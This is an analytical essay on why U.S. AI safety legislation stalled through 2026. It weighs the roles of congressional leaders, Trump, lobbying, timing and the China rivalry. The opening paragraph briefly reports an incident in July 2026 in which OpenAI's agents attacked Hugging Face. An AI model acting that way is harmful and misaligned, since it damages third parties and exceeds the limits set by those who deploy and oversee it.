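Congress often finds bipartisan majorities after a crisis. Solender cites the Congress that passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The closest AI came to such a crisis was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and AI company staff then issued public warnings. Within weeks senators were discussing powers that the Commerce Committee had not taken up in 2024.

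House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted, saying on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. He also said that AI legislation could not be rushed, WLRN reported. The House then left for six weeks without acting, so even a bill that passed the Senate in September would have had to wait until after the election.

Trump went further the next day, calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and citing Chinese president Xi Jinping as saying that China would not stand in AI's way. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but executives asking for rules that could ruin them would also be good evidence that they believed their own warnings.

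A company's support can weaken a proposal when legislators suspect that the company will benefit from it. Hawley already wanted regulation, but the industry's calls for it did not win him over. He said that AI executives were also backing measures he believed would exempt them from antitrust law, let them collaborate and give them a role in writing the rules, and he answered with "no, no, no".

The Democrats' victory in November will remove Johnson as an obstacle, though Trump will still be able to veto bills. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to replace Johnson as speaker in January 2027, and Schumer will lead the Senate majority. House Democrats and Republicans have also started an AI safety caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

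A new majority has not yet agreed on a bill, though supporters of the measures under discussion may all vote for some law. In early December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no clear consensus on which ideas a final law would include. Members were considering safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a way to shut systems off. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence.

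### How strong each explanation is

The best-supported explanation is that no proposal had enough agreement behind it to persuade the leaders to spend time on it. This fits every case, including the framework that never became a bill, the milder bill that passed its committee, and the talks of 2026. Even if Romney's group had introduced S.5616 in April 2024 and Cantwell had given it a markup, the bill would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the Republican-controlled House. S.3312 had more sponsors and required less of companies, but it did not get a floor vote, so a better-managed Romney bill probably would not have gotten one either.

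Timing explains how the proposals ended better than it explains why they lacked support. An outline could not become law, and a bill introduced in the last 15 days of a Congress had almost no chance of passing. But if the proposals had started earlier, they would mainly have failed at a later stage.

Opposition from people who could block legislation is well documented for particular bills, but not for the two original proposals. Cruz stopped S.1993 and Warner's bill. Johnson ruled out House action in September 2026, and every proposal since 2025 has faced a possible veto from Trump. Opposition from these three men cannot explain why the relevant committee did not take up Romney's framework in 2024, when a Democrat ran that committee and the president favoured legislation.

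The election, competition with China and voters' indifference all plausibly contributed. Senators themselves cited the first two, which is some evidence, but politicians may choose the reasons that sound best. Negotiations became much more serious as public concern rose by 2026, as one would expect if voters mattered. But cyberattacks and warnings from inside the companies came in the same period, so their effects cannot be separated from that of public concern.

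Committee jurisdiction and corporate lobbying are only plausible explanations. The sponsors' lack of seats on the Commerce Committee is suggestive, and companies certainly opposed licences, but no one has linked either fact to a particular senator's decision not to act. The advocates' shortage of lobbyists and Schumer's closed forums may also have reduced support, though again no one has linked them to a particular senator's decision. Hickok and Rotenberg blame the forums for the public's poor understanding of the proposals.

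The explanation with the least support is that companies' voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order took the place of legislation. The Biden administration wanted Congress to go further, and Congress did not act after Trump revoked the order. Only a senator's papers or a candid former aide could show that any potential vote for licensing was lost in 2023 because a senator decided the White House had done enough.
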